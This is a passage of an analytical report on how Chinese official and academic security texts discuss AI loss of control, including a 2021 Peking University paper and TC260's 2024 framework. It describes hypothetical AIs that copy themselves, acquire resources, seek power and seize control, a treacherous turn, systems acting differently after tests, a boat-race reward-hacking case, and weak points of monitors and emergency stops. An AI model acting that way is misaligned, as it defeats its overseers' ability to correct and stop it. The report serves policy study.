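# Loss of control over AI in Chinese security writing

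## Chinese security writing and the meanings of 失控

Loss of control over AI is the possibility that people will no longer be able to direct, correct or stop an AI system they have built. Researchers in many countries discuss it, and it also appears in Chinese official documents. In September 2024 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which includes among the risks of AI a future system that copies itself, acquires resources on its own and tries to seize control from humans.

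The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (shikong), is an everyday word used of cars, crowds, tempers and wars as well as AI, so a security text that contains it may have nothing to do with an AI escaping its makers. Chinese security writing comes from the country's security agencies, its internet regulator, its armed forces and defence scholars, and academics who study national and international security. Judging how much these people worry about AI escaping human control requires knowing what they mean by their words and who is speaking, since a statement by Xi Jinping carries more weight than one by a doctoral student.

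### Who writes, and with what authority

Specialists in Chinese politics judge how authoritative an official comment is by the rank of the body that issues it. *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) ranks sources this way, drawing on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China. Speeches by top leaders and statements by ministry spokespeople are highly authoritative. So is an editorial in People's Daily, because it represents the newspaper and therefore the Communist Party's Central Committee, which sponsors it. Articles signed by individual scholars or party members have less authority than commentary produced or approved by a committee.

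Leaders' texts have the most authority but often the least detail. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. As Singer, Elmgren and Guest noted in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), the decision did not specify which risks the system should address. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. Neither text necessarily means that the party's leaders had an escaping AI in mind.

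Ministries also address the public directly. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, posts warnings on the messaging app WeChat, including warnings about AI in 2025. According to *AI* (Lan, 2025), an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, the ministry warned that attackers can poison the data on which developers train a model, and that AI can become an "ideological instigator" that manipulates public opinion. Such posts come from the ministry itself but create no legal duty.

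Standards documents rank lower and go into far more detail. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and much of AI. *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024) explains that the committee works with industry experts to turn cybersecurity policy from above into something companies can follow. TC260's AI frameworks are not binding. China Media Project described the 2024 version as a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", and the CAC announcement that Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the 2025 version as a "technical document" of the committee. Parts of a framework can later become standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) traces how, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan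 of the standards it would need, and how some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. The paper also notes that laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part in the 2025 version, which makes it a fair sample of what Chinese specialists and their regulator could agree to publish.

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2024) calls it the "authoritative voice" of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. The newspaper sells subscriptions but reported no other business activity in 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026). Global Times, a mass-market paper that belongs to People's Daily, is a commercial venture, and Miller says it has no real authority for that reason.

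Even in military writing, much is only opinion. Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, advises readers to look closely at authorship and affiliation. He argues that armies need a professional conversation about equipment and tactics to conduct fast, highly coordinated operations, and that they can hold it only in open publications. Most of the views published there, in his account, therefore do not state what the PLA intends. For books, he recommends guidelines from CNA, an American research organisation, under which authoritative books usually name principal editors and an editorial committee, while less authoritative ones name individual authors.

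Most scholars' articles are not official policy either. Their first pages often show both a link to the state and its limits. Su Ruolin (苏若林) and Jia Kai's (贾开) *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), on the dangers of treating AI like nuclear technology, credits a state social-science grant but adds 文责自负, meaning that the authors alone are responsible for the text. Weng Chunlu's (翁春露) *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) proposes safety limits to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains party officials, and worked under a state grant on national security law, but neither the school nor the grant makes his proposal party policy.

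Scholars draw on policy and sometimes influence it. Zhang Xin (张欣), in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece for Global Times, begins with Xi's remark to the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and calls the remark the basic guide for China's approach. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China and frequent advisers to high-level leaders. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the advisory body under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the demand that AI always remain under human control. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that many of the academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policymaking. These observations can both be true, because a few well-placed scholars advise the leadership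 while many more publish without that access. An ordinary journal article is therefore good evidence of what its author thinks and of what the authorities allow in print, but much weaker evidence of what the government will do.

Officials and scholars both use the Comprehensive National Security Concept (总体国家安全观), which Xi announced in 2014 with a list of eleven fields of security, including politics, territory, the economy, culture, ecology and nuclear matters. Later official lists have about twenty, including data and AI. Under the concept, almost any part of national life can become a matter of national security, so a writer who applies it to AI can go through the fields and note what AI could do to each. In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, Zhang Yanhua (张彦华) and Xu Fan (徐帆) consider only political security but still find separate risks to China's sovereignty in cyberspace, its ideology and its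 political system. Zhang Xin's opinion piece lists algorithmic bias, data abuse, privacy leaks, deepfakes, job losses and ethical failures before it reaches 技术失控, "technology out of control". When a risk appears at the end of such a list, readers can tell that the writer knows of it, but little about how much it worries the writer. Some critics of this approach start from the same concept. *人工智能发展的系统性风险治理*, a journal article on the systemic risks of AI, argues that governing risks type by type leaves no common measure between them and fails to cover public security and national security together.

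### The vocabulary

The two characters of 失控 mean "lose" and "control", and Chinese grammar lets a writer leave out who lost control of what. The word has no settled technical meaning. *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, proposes a definition because its author, the military lawyer Li Qiang, found none for AI in Chinese literature.

可控 (kekong), "controllable", is the last word of the official formula 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used a longer version, which said that AI technology should become steadily more safe, reliable, controllable and fair. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, quoted it in the preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). The word can also simply mean "manageable", as when *超越二元论* (2025), by Qi Haotian (祁昊天), calls the risks of commercial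 AI 相对可控, "fairly manageable". In 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", it refers to China's control over its own technology, free from dependence on foreign technology. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), by Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎), Zhang Yuhuai (张玉槐) and colleagues, appeared in a journal section with 自主可控 in its title, but its abstract is concerned with human control over machines, and uses 不可控性, "uncontrollability", for the danger that a machine might develop a will of its own.

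安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security". Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) uses "security" for a document that TC260 itself calls a "Safety" framework in English. English writers on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and unwanted behaviour and "security" for protection against attackers. A Chinese text on AI 安全 can be about either, or about censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out 安全 evaluations, and Singer and colleagues found that these focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. An official who calls for more AI 安全 may therefore want chatbots to avoid politically sensitive subjects.

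Two longer phrases are much less ambiguous. 脱离人类控制 means "break away from human control", and its grammar makes the AI the one that breaks away. It appears in the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework (Framework 2.0), in the entry on an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The English text in the Tsinghua glossary has "loss of human control" there, which drops the sense of breaking away. The phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", states the corresponding goal. Almost any writer can support that demand, whether they fear a careless operator, a reckless general or a machine with its own aims, so the phrase is a sign of concern about escape only in context.

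### Four senses of loss of control

In Chinese security texts, loss of control over AI can mean operational failure, uncontrolled spread, escalation or escape. These meanings differ in who loses control and in how a government would respond.

Operational failure means that a system breaks down or behaves wrongly because of a fault, misuse or an attack. For example, a software error might make a city's driverless buses ignore red lights until engineers switch them off. TC260's 2024 framework uses this sense in its entry on AI in finance, energy, transport and other services, where the system has no aims of its own. The official English lists "loss of control" alongside degraded performance and interruption, and gives improper use or external attacks as causes.

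In uncontrolled spread, dangerous knowledge or capability passes beyond the authorities' control. If a terrorist cell downloads a free AI model and learns from it how to make a nerve agent, the state has lost control, even though the AI obeyed its user. Framework 2.0 has an entry on this kind of risk, covering nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer read it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI models inevitably absorb knowledge with both military and civilian uses during training.

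Soldiers and diplomats use 失控 in the sense of escalation, when commanders lose control of a weapon, a crisis or a war. For example, if two navies let software choose their responses to each other, a collision at sea could turn within minutes into a missile exchange that neither admiral ordered. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, came close to this sense on 11 March 2026, when he criticised the US military for letting AI influence war decisions too much and for giving algorithms power over life and death. Tencent News carried his remarks under the headline *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, which calls for human primacy and for 防止失控, "preventing loss of control", rendered in English as "avoid technological runaway".

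In an escape, an AI system acts against human authority and people cannot stop or correct it. For example, an AI that runs a company's servers might discover a plan to replace it, then copy itself to computers abroad and block every attempt to shut it down. The self-replicating system in TC260's 2024 framework and the entry with 脱离人类控制 in Framework 2.0 both fall into this category.

The senses sometimes overlap. The Tsinghua glossary quotes a Chinese white paper on AI agents, systems that carry out actions over many steps, in which 行为失控 ("behavioural loss of control") means that an agent leaves its intended course because of mismatched objectives, failures of resource management or gradual drift. This is an operational failure while the operators can still halt the agent, and becomes an escape if they cannot. Distinguishing the senses matters in practice because they call for very different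 remedies. Sheehan and Singer report that the countermeasures in Framework 2.0 include keeping sensitive material out of training data to address weapons knowledge, and a circuit breaker or one-click control for extreme situations to address loss of human control.

A search that merely counts 失控 will include passages about AI that remains under human control and miss some about AI that escapes it. In the passages of Framework 2.0 that the Tsinghua glossary reproduces, the heading on weapons knowledge contains 失控, although the risk there is that terrorists use an AI that does what they ask. The heading on escape, which concerns self-aware AI, does not contain the word. Dropping 失控 from the search would also miss relevant material, because another passage uses it for risks that threaten human survival and development.

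Searching the 2024 framework in English for "loss of control" raises a similar problem. In the framework's classification of risks, the search finds the entry on failing services but misses the entry on escape, which uses "uncontrollable" and "seize control from humans". Translators also sometimes render 失控 as "runaway", as in the English version of the defence ministry headline. Counting 可控 would be even less reliable, because it would include mentions of self-reliant technology and manageable commercial risk.

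A usable count has to include the longer phrases, and it requires reading each passage to record the sense of 失控 and the rank of whoever issued the text. In some passages the sense will be unclear. Zhang Xin's 技术失控 could mean a crashed payment system or a rebellious machine, and the list it appears in doesn't make clear which.

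## A 2021 engineering paper on the dangers of strong AI

In June 2021, more than three years before TC260 published its first framework, Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and five other computer scientists at Peking University published a paper in Chinese about an AI that improves itself, becomes conscious and may stop obeying people. The journal gives its English title as *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper does not use the word 失控 ("loss of control"). Much of its discussion of an AI turning against its makers comes from one Western book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

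### The authors and the academy's study

The journal, 中国工程科学, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government on engineering. The academy also paid for the research, through a consulting project on the 安全 and self-reliance of "new-generation" AI. The paper was therefore commissioned advice, which gives it more weight than an ordinary journal article.

Strong AI was only one of the project's subjects. *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Gao Lei, Fu Yongquan and colleagues, covers China's AI chips and software, sets goals for 2025 and 2035, and asks for a place in the national science plan and more research money. The same issue of the journal has *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索* (2021), on groups of unmanned vehicles that work together. It predicts that the technology will transform national defence and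 describes research on its safety as having barely begun.

Two of the seven were senior figures. In 2017 Huang Tiejun, then head of Peking University's computer science department, sat on a conference panel about whether big data and deep learning could lead to general AI, transcribed in 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017). Wu Fei, Yang Chunhua and colleagues' *人工智能的回顾与展望* (2018), a review of AI research, has sixteen authors, including Gao Wen, staff of the national science foundation and a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

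Huang and Yu Zhaofei, another of the seven, worked on brain-like machines, which are computers modelled on the structure of the brain. They surveyed these machines with Liu Yijun in *类脑机的思想与体系结构综述* (2019). In the 2021 paper, the seven expected that within about twenty years scientists would analyse human and animal brains in much finer detail, and that a brain-like machine could then become the physical basis of strong AI. They wrote about eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their argument does not involve chatbots trained on huge amounts of text.

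Chinese scientists disagreed about whether anyone should build strong AI. Liu and colleagues cite Zhou Zhihua, who wrote in 2018 that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI and advised against working on it. They also cite Huang's own reply that people could not stop the evolution of intelligence and should not settle for weak AI. They side with Huang, and ask for safeguards and codes of conduct for researchers. They complain that Chinese universities and companies paid far more attention to developing AI than to making it safe, and that China lagged behind the international frontier on AI safety. The question of whether to build strong AI was still open in 2023, when *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun 2023) reported a survey on it in China.

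### Three sources of danger

The Chinese term 强人工智能, "strong AI", suggests consciousness. The philosopher John Searle used the English phrase in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" (quoted in the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*). Engineers more often mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), one system that can do many kinds of task. Liu and colleagues combine the two meanings under the label 强人工智能(AGI). They first define it by its generality, then add that the idea of AGI stresses consciousness and that such a system might become a "machine with a soul". The philosophical sense has lasted in Chinese, as in *认知相对论*, a 2024 article on how to reach strong AI, where Li Yujian argues that what matters is whether a system is conscious, however powerful it is.

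The first danger the paper describes is that of models nobody can explain. If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate from statistics how often its diagnoses are right, but they cannot tell which facts about the patient led to this one, or whether noise in the signal distorted it. An attacker could exploit that gap in their knowledge.

Algorithms and hardware can also be unreliable. A European rocket failed because a number needed more digits than the hardware could hold, and the Wall Street "flash crash" resulted from a wrong assumption built into a trading system. According to the paper, hackers can be expected to attack AGI as they attack other software. Up to this point, the paper describes only operational failures.

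The remaining source of danger they identify is 自主意识的不可控性, the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness. They write that people can control the initial system well, but that a system that designs the rules of its own evolution may do so far more efficiently than people can. Each improvement makes the next one faster, until the system is far beyond human understanding. A conscious AGI could also pool its knowledge with others like it and gradually take over human activities, and lawyers would not know whether to treat it as a person or as property.

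The argument depends little on consciousness. A program that rewrites itself could escape its makers' control without any inner experience, and courts would face the legal puzzle even if the machine always obeyed. The paper never defines 自主意识 ("autonomous consciousness") or explains how anyone would detect it. People should start worrying much earlier if self-improvement is enough to cause loss of control than if consciousness is required.

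### Capability, motivation and behaviour

Liu and colleagues propose assessing the risk under three headings. For capability, they use a metaphor by the roboticist Hans Moravec, taken from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Human abilities form a landscape where height represents how hard a task is for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of intelligence itself. Until then, people control how algorithms develop, and afterwards computers take over that work.

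Under motivation, Liu and colleagues ask how to build a robust AGI, how to keep control of AI weapons without a destructive arms race, and how to stop AI from worsening inequality. They then discuss the 背叛转折, Bostrom's "treacherous turn". In Bostrom's account, an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its goals, and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Liu and colleagues' version is vaguer. They see no need to worry while an AI is weak and people can control it, but once it surpasses people in every respect and has human-like consciousness, they say, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. They leave out the calculated good behaviour and add consciousness, which Bostrom's AI does not need.

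Some of the calculation reappears in the paper's discussion of behaviour, which compares people and AGI to a principal and an agent, as when an owner hires a manager, except that this agent can work out its own strategies. An AGI's behaviour in early tests therefore cannot show how reliable it will be later. This is probably the paper's most useful point for anyone who has to approve an AI system, because it applies to any system that might act differently once tests are over. However, the assessment as a whole is a set of questions, with no measurements or thresholds that a regulator could apply.

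### The proposed defences

For the research stage, the authors want explainable models, standard designs and training data, and strict limits on an AGI's "underlying value orientation" (底层价值取向). They doubt that programmers can write values directly into such complex code, so they imagine one network that holds values and another that chooses actions, with explicit rules forbidding the second from taking particular wrong actions. Monitoring software would compare the sequence of actions with acceptable values, and an outside mechanism would interrupt the system if its actions departed from them.

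This plan relies on interrupting the system rather than predicting its behaviour, so the paper's warning about early tests does not undermine it. But it assumes that the monitor can recognise a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps, and that the AGI cannot disable the monitor. The paper discusses neither problem, although its authors expect the system eventually to surpass people in every field.

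Liu and colleagues' research recommendations are also in tension with their risk assessment. To make AGI easier to explain, they recommend meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, so that AGI might "produce autonomous consciousness" as humans do. They had listed the uncontrollability of that consciousness as a danger. In their conclusion they want AGI, for the sake of privacy, to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with recommending either meta-learning or autonomous consciousness.

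For the stage when AGI is in use, the authors turn to 动机选择, "motivation selection", meaning that people choose what the system will want before it becomes too capable to correct. They take four methods from Bostrom:

- Direct specification gives the system rules or goals. Rules fail because nobody can write one for every situation, and Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human leaves "harm" and "human" undefined. Goals fail because a system can reach them in unwanted ways: told to make people smile, it might stimulate their facial muscles.
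- Domesticity shapes the system's motives so that it keeps its own ambitions small. The Chinese word the authors use, 驯化, also means taming an animal.
- Augmentation starts with an agent whose motives are already good and makes it more intelligent, with the risk that the motives change or break on the way.
- Indirect normativity gives the system a procedure for working out the right standards, and leaves the working out to the system.

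The paper also proposes loading human values into an AI, because people cannot foresee every case or watch its motives continuously. It suggests using evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score best, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. But it concedes that human values evolved over a very long time and suit human brains, so copying the process might work only for a complete simulation of a brain.

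The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* five times and none of its other 22 references more than once. It mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, in one sentence, as an example of foreign interest in the subject, although that work deals with faults in the kind of machine learning people were using at the time. The conclusion has no citations but closely follows Bostrom. According to it, the default result of an intelligence explosion is certain catastrophe, and people should arrange the initial conditions so that the outcome at least stays within acceptable bounds. Bostrom opens his chapter on the control problem with the same proposal.

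### Wang Yanyu and strong AI without consciousness

In *人工智能风险研究* (2020), published ten months earlier, Wang Yanyu (王彦雨), a historian of science at the Institute for the History of Natural Science of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rejected consciousness as the cause. He considered research on AI risk as a whole, including strong AI, neglected. He complained that Chinese scholars confused risk with ethics or limited it to data, algorithms and information security. He cited a 2018 white paper from the research institute CAICT that sorted AI risk into network, data, algorithm, information, social and national security. The white paper had no separate category for AI beyond human control, although its introduction, in *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper”* (DigiChina, 2019), traced public worry about AI from Asimov to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

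Wang uses 失控 (loss of control) as a heading. He applies the term to a system that can learn and that, without effective supervision, departs from its original goal. His examples include a robot that crushed a technician in Germany in 2015, a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game and that circled endlessly to collect points, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the aircraft's automatic system overrode the pilots. This report classifies these as operational failures.

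Wang uses "strong AI 1" to mean an AI that awakens at some moment and sets out to control people. He considers it a philosophical idea that nobody can build, citing the neuroscientist Pu Muming (蒲慕明), who said that brain science could not yet explain how consciousness arises. Wang fears "strong AI 2", a system that can change its goals or form new ones and then act on them. He sees seven routes to it, including systems that learn from one another, systems that improve their own code, and robots whose behaviour drifts from its original purpose.

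His evidence for these routes is weak. He mentions a Russian-made robot, Promobot IR77, that twice tried to leave its laboratory in 2016, and Google's AutoML, which he says could invent new AI systems entirely outside human control. But a robot can leave a room without having formed a goal, and AutoML searched for better designs for a task its engineers had set. His distinction is still sound, and it is more useful than the 2021 paper's, because an observer can check whether a system pursues a goal nobody gave it, while there is no agreed way to check whether a system is conscious.

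Wang doubted that existing governance could contain either present or future risks. He counted more than seventy ethical codes, which had no penalties. About 2,400 researchers and developers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, but two months later Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons. In his view, companies gave in to financial incentives, and scientists believed that research should have no forbidden zones. He expected scientists to keep making AI more autonomous, so he thought strong AI 2 was very likely given enough time. He wanted red lines for research, with fines, loss of funding and prosecution for those who crossed them. His examples of failed governance are mostly foreign, and he discusses no Chinese regulator in that part of the article.

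He also drew on Western writers, including Bostrom, Norbert Wiener and Vernor Vinge, and on a colleague, Liu Yidong (刘益东), who had studied 致毁知识, knowledge that makes destruction possible, since 1999. Liu Yidong thought AI could threaten people before it surpassed them, by producing such knowledge. This danger is closer to uncontrolled spread than to escape. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (2020), published in the same journal issue as Wang's article and under the same grant, Liu argued that every line of defence against major technological risk had serious holes.

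Other Chinese scholars were arguing over consciousness. In the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* attributes the danger to self-consciousness rather than capacity, the position that Wang rejected. You and Zhou (2018), at Xiamen University, found that research on machine consciousness had made no progress on awareness itself. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, the law professor Ye Liangfang denied that AI could ever develop consciousness or receive it from people, and concluded that it could not be a criminal. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, a Marxist analysis, Yuan Wei held that AI's benefits and risks come from how people use it, and ultimately from their economic system.

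### Later official texts

A clause in TC260's 2024 framework about a future AI that becomes self-aware resembles the 2021 paper, but no known citation connects it to Liu and colleagues or to Wang. The drafters could have found the idea in Bostrom, in films, or in the general Chinese debate. The journal's web page for the 2021 paper lists 23,817 visits and no citations. Such counters miss many citations, so the paper may have been cited, but the count doesn't support a claim of influence.

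The links to later academic writing are no stronger. In 2025 Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, complained that earlier studies had treated AI like any other social risk, much as Wang had five years before. By then, writers on the most extreme risks had newer remedies to discuss. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, weighs "superalignment", the effort to keep an AI far more capable than people in line with human intentions, and the proposal for a "scientist AI", which critics often consider too idealistic.

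## The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), the passage about a self-aware AI that competes with people for control is one sentence long. The rest of the document, 27 pages in the official English version, mostly deals with problems companies and regulators already had in 2024, such as biased answers, leaked data, stolen models, fake videos and illegal content. How much the sentence reveals about official thinking depends on its exact wording and on whether the framework attaches any measures to it.

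### The committee and the initiative behind the framework

TC260 published the framework on 9 September 2024 at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou. According to Xinhua, the Standardization Administration, the government body for national standards, formed TC260. The committee's members write technical standards, and they wrote the framework in a similar style. It lists steps that developers, service providers and users "should" take, but sets no penalties or deadlines. Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, reported for China Daily that the committee presented the document as "essential technical guidance". AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as applying mainly to the private sector.

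The regulator still publicly supported the framework. *Update to China's AI framework* (MLex, 2024) reports that Gao Lin, who directs the CAC bureau that coordinates cybersecurity, called it one of the government's "landmark achievements". He was praising the whole document, so this is not evidence of his views on any particular risk in it.

The framework's opening paragraph says it was written to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. China launched the Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that cooperate with its infrastructure programme (Liu Shiqiang 刘世强 and Xu Huiyuan 徐惠嫄, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, 2025, an article on China's plan for governing AI safety worldwide). The Initiative is a short list of proposals to all countries. Its preamble describes AI's risks as 难以预知, "hard to foresee", and says AI governance bears on the fate of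 all humanity.

One of the proposals concerns human control. It calls for tests that sort AI systems by level of risk, and for the organisations that research and develop AI (研发主体) to make it more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The government did not describe how humans might lose that control, so TC260's drafters wrote a scenario themselves.

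The Framework takes much else from the Initiative. Its first principle describes security as "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable", the same four adjectives in the same order. The Initiative objected to countries cutting off AI supply chains, and the Framework lists this as a risk. The Initiative also supported an AI body under the United Nations, which the Framework includes among its governance measures. The Framework omits the Initiative's appeal to countries, above all the major powers, to be prudent about military AI, and so does not cover loss of control in the sense of escalation.

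### Five clauses about an uncontrollable AI

The framework's sentence on loss of control is entry 3.2.4(c), titled in English "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The only cause it gives is the fast development of AI technologies, and it then lists five things an AI might do.

The first is to acquire external resources autonomously. TC260 gives no examples, but the resources are probably computing power, money, data, or accounts on other people's systems. If an AI rents extra servers to finish a job with its company's permission, it has acquired outside resources, but nobody would call that an escape. "Autonomously" seems to refer to cases such as an AI opening an account that no one approved and paying for it with the company's card. TC260 does not indicate where the line lies for the many cases in between, such as an AI with a general instruction to get the job done.

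The framework next lists self-replication. This is dangerous when an AI copies itself onto a machine its operators do not control, because switching off the original then no longer stops it. Companies copy their own models onto thousands of machines without this danger. A copy needs a computer to run on, so this clause is linked to the one about resources. Engineers could test for both behaviours, for example by giving a model access to a simulated cloud account and watching what it does.

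Nobody could run a comparable test for the third clause, in which the AI becomes self-aware. TC260 also does not explain whether an AI would need self-awareness to do the other four things, and Liu Yuqing and colleagues' 2021 paper is ambiguous on the same point.

The fourth clause, "seeking for external power", is ambiguous in English because "power" could mean electricity. The Chinese text of the corresponding entry in Framework 2.0 uses 权力, which means authority over people (electric power is 电力). The clause there, and very likely in the 2024 version, therefore means that an AI might try to gain influence over institutions or their decisions. The framework again gives no example.

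In the last entry, an AI goes beyond evading supervision and attempts to seize control from humans. This is the document's clearest case of escape and the only entry in which an AI has aims opposed to those of people. The Framework does not explain how an AI would come to have such aims, which engineers would need to know to prevent it. It mentions neither badly chosen training goals nor systems that behave well in tests and differently afterwards, though Western writers about catastrophic risk spend most of their effort on these problems.

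### "Cannot be ruled out" and "there is a risk"

The official English text of the 2024 framework says "there is a risk" that all this will happen, while the Chinese reportedly says that it "cannot be ruled out" (不排除, literally "not exclude"). The Chinese phrase appears in the matching entry of Framework 2.0, which Li Qiang quotes in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The English texts of both versions list the same five steps in the same order, so the 2024 Chinese text very probably had the phrase too.

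不排除 ("does not rule out") is a cautious expression. A police spokesman might use it the morning after a fire to say that investigators are still considering arson, without suggesting that they expect to find it. "There is a risk" is slightly stronger because it asserts that a danger exists. Both texts show that TC260 regards the scenario as possible, but neither text is a prediction, so quoting the English as an official Chinese prediction overstates TC260's position.

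The Chinese and English also differ on cause and effect, assuming again that the 2024 Chinese matched the later version. In the Chinese, 风险 ("risk") comes only at the end. The drafters do not rule out AI getting resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and these developments bring with them (带来) the risk that it will contend with humans for control. The 2024 English lists all five as equally at risk of happening. It also uses the verb "seize", which suggests taking control, while 争夺 means to contend or fight over something, with the outcome open.

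Ordinary translators' choices explain the differences between the Chinese and English texts well enough, and the later English text in the Tsinghua glossary counts against the idea that TC260 made the English more alarming for foreign readers. The glossary text also drops 不排除, but it says that AI "may" make sudden leaps and that this "could" lead it to compete for control, which is milder than the 2024 English.

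### One entry in twenty-six

TC260 sorts AI's risks into two groups, those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its applications. Each group has thirteen entries.

| Group | Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Reasoning nobody can trace, bias, invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Collection without consent, poisoned training data |
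| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors, interrupted chip supplies |
| Applications | Cyberspace | 5 | Illegal content, fake faces that pass identity checks |
| Applications | Real world | 3 | Failing services, crime, help with weapons |
| Applications | Cognition | 2 | Information cocoons, cognitive warfare |
| Applications | Ethics | 3 | Discrimination, upheaval in the social order, uncontrollable AI |

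Uncontrollable AI is the last of the framework's twenty-six risks, and the only one whose title places the risk in the future. It is listed under ethics, alongside discrimination against groups of people and changes in attitudes to employment, fertility and education. This classification is fairly normal in Chinese policy, so it does not show that TC260 took the danger lightly. The ethical norms that Xue Lan's advisory body issued in 2021 already required that AI always remain under human control. In April 2025 CCID, a state research institute for the electronics and information industry, published *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, a study of AI ethics that lists 失控性风险 ("loss-of-control risk") as the last of five ethical risks.

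The framework's placement of uncontrollable AI among application risks is harder to defend. TC260 attributes AI's risks to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse or malicious use by people. An AI that wants power would have acquired that aim while developers were building and training it, so the aim would be inherent in the technology, however carefully customers used it. The placement matters in practice because the framework's closing table assigns very different countermeasures to inherent and application risks. For inherent risks from models and algorithms, TC260 prescribes research on explainability. For uncontrollable AI, the table has one technical measure, 4.2.4(b), which requires "emergency management and control measures" for AI in government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health.

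A power company could comply by fitting its grid-management AI with an emergency stop and training staff to use it, which would help if the AI misbehaved. But the requirement depends on where a system is used, not how capable it is, so it may not cover a far more capable model in a research laboratory. An emergency stop at the power company would also do little about an AI that had already copied itself to a server elsewhere, which is what the entry describes.

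The table is rough, however, and its pairings don't support much interpretation. Entry 3.2.2(a) covers failing services, where "loss of control" means operational failure. Emergency controls for key sectors would suit it, but TC260 instead assigns it measure 4.2.2(b), which calls for tracing the end use of AI systems to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction. That measure would not help a bank whose trading system had crashed. The table also lists the emergency controls as a response to changing views on fertility. TC260 may simply have matched the paragraphs in a hurry.

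The framework's main text proposes specific measures against the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons: developers should keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data, providers should remove features that users might abuse, and customers' use of a system should be traceable. It proposes nothing comparable against an AI that copies itself or gathers resources. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning the dangers of the most advanced systems, but judged that its technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". That criticism is slightly harsh on the weapons measures, but it is entirely fair about self-copying and resource gathering.

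### Control without any mention of escape

Several other provisions would make an escape less likely or easier to notice, whether or not the drafters had it in mind.

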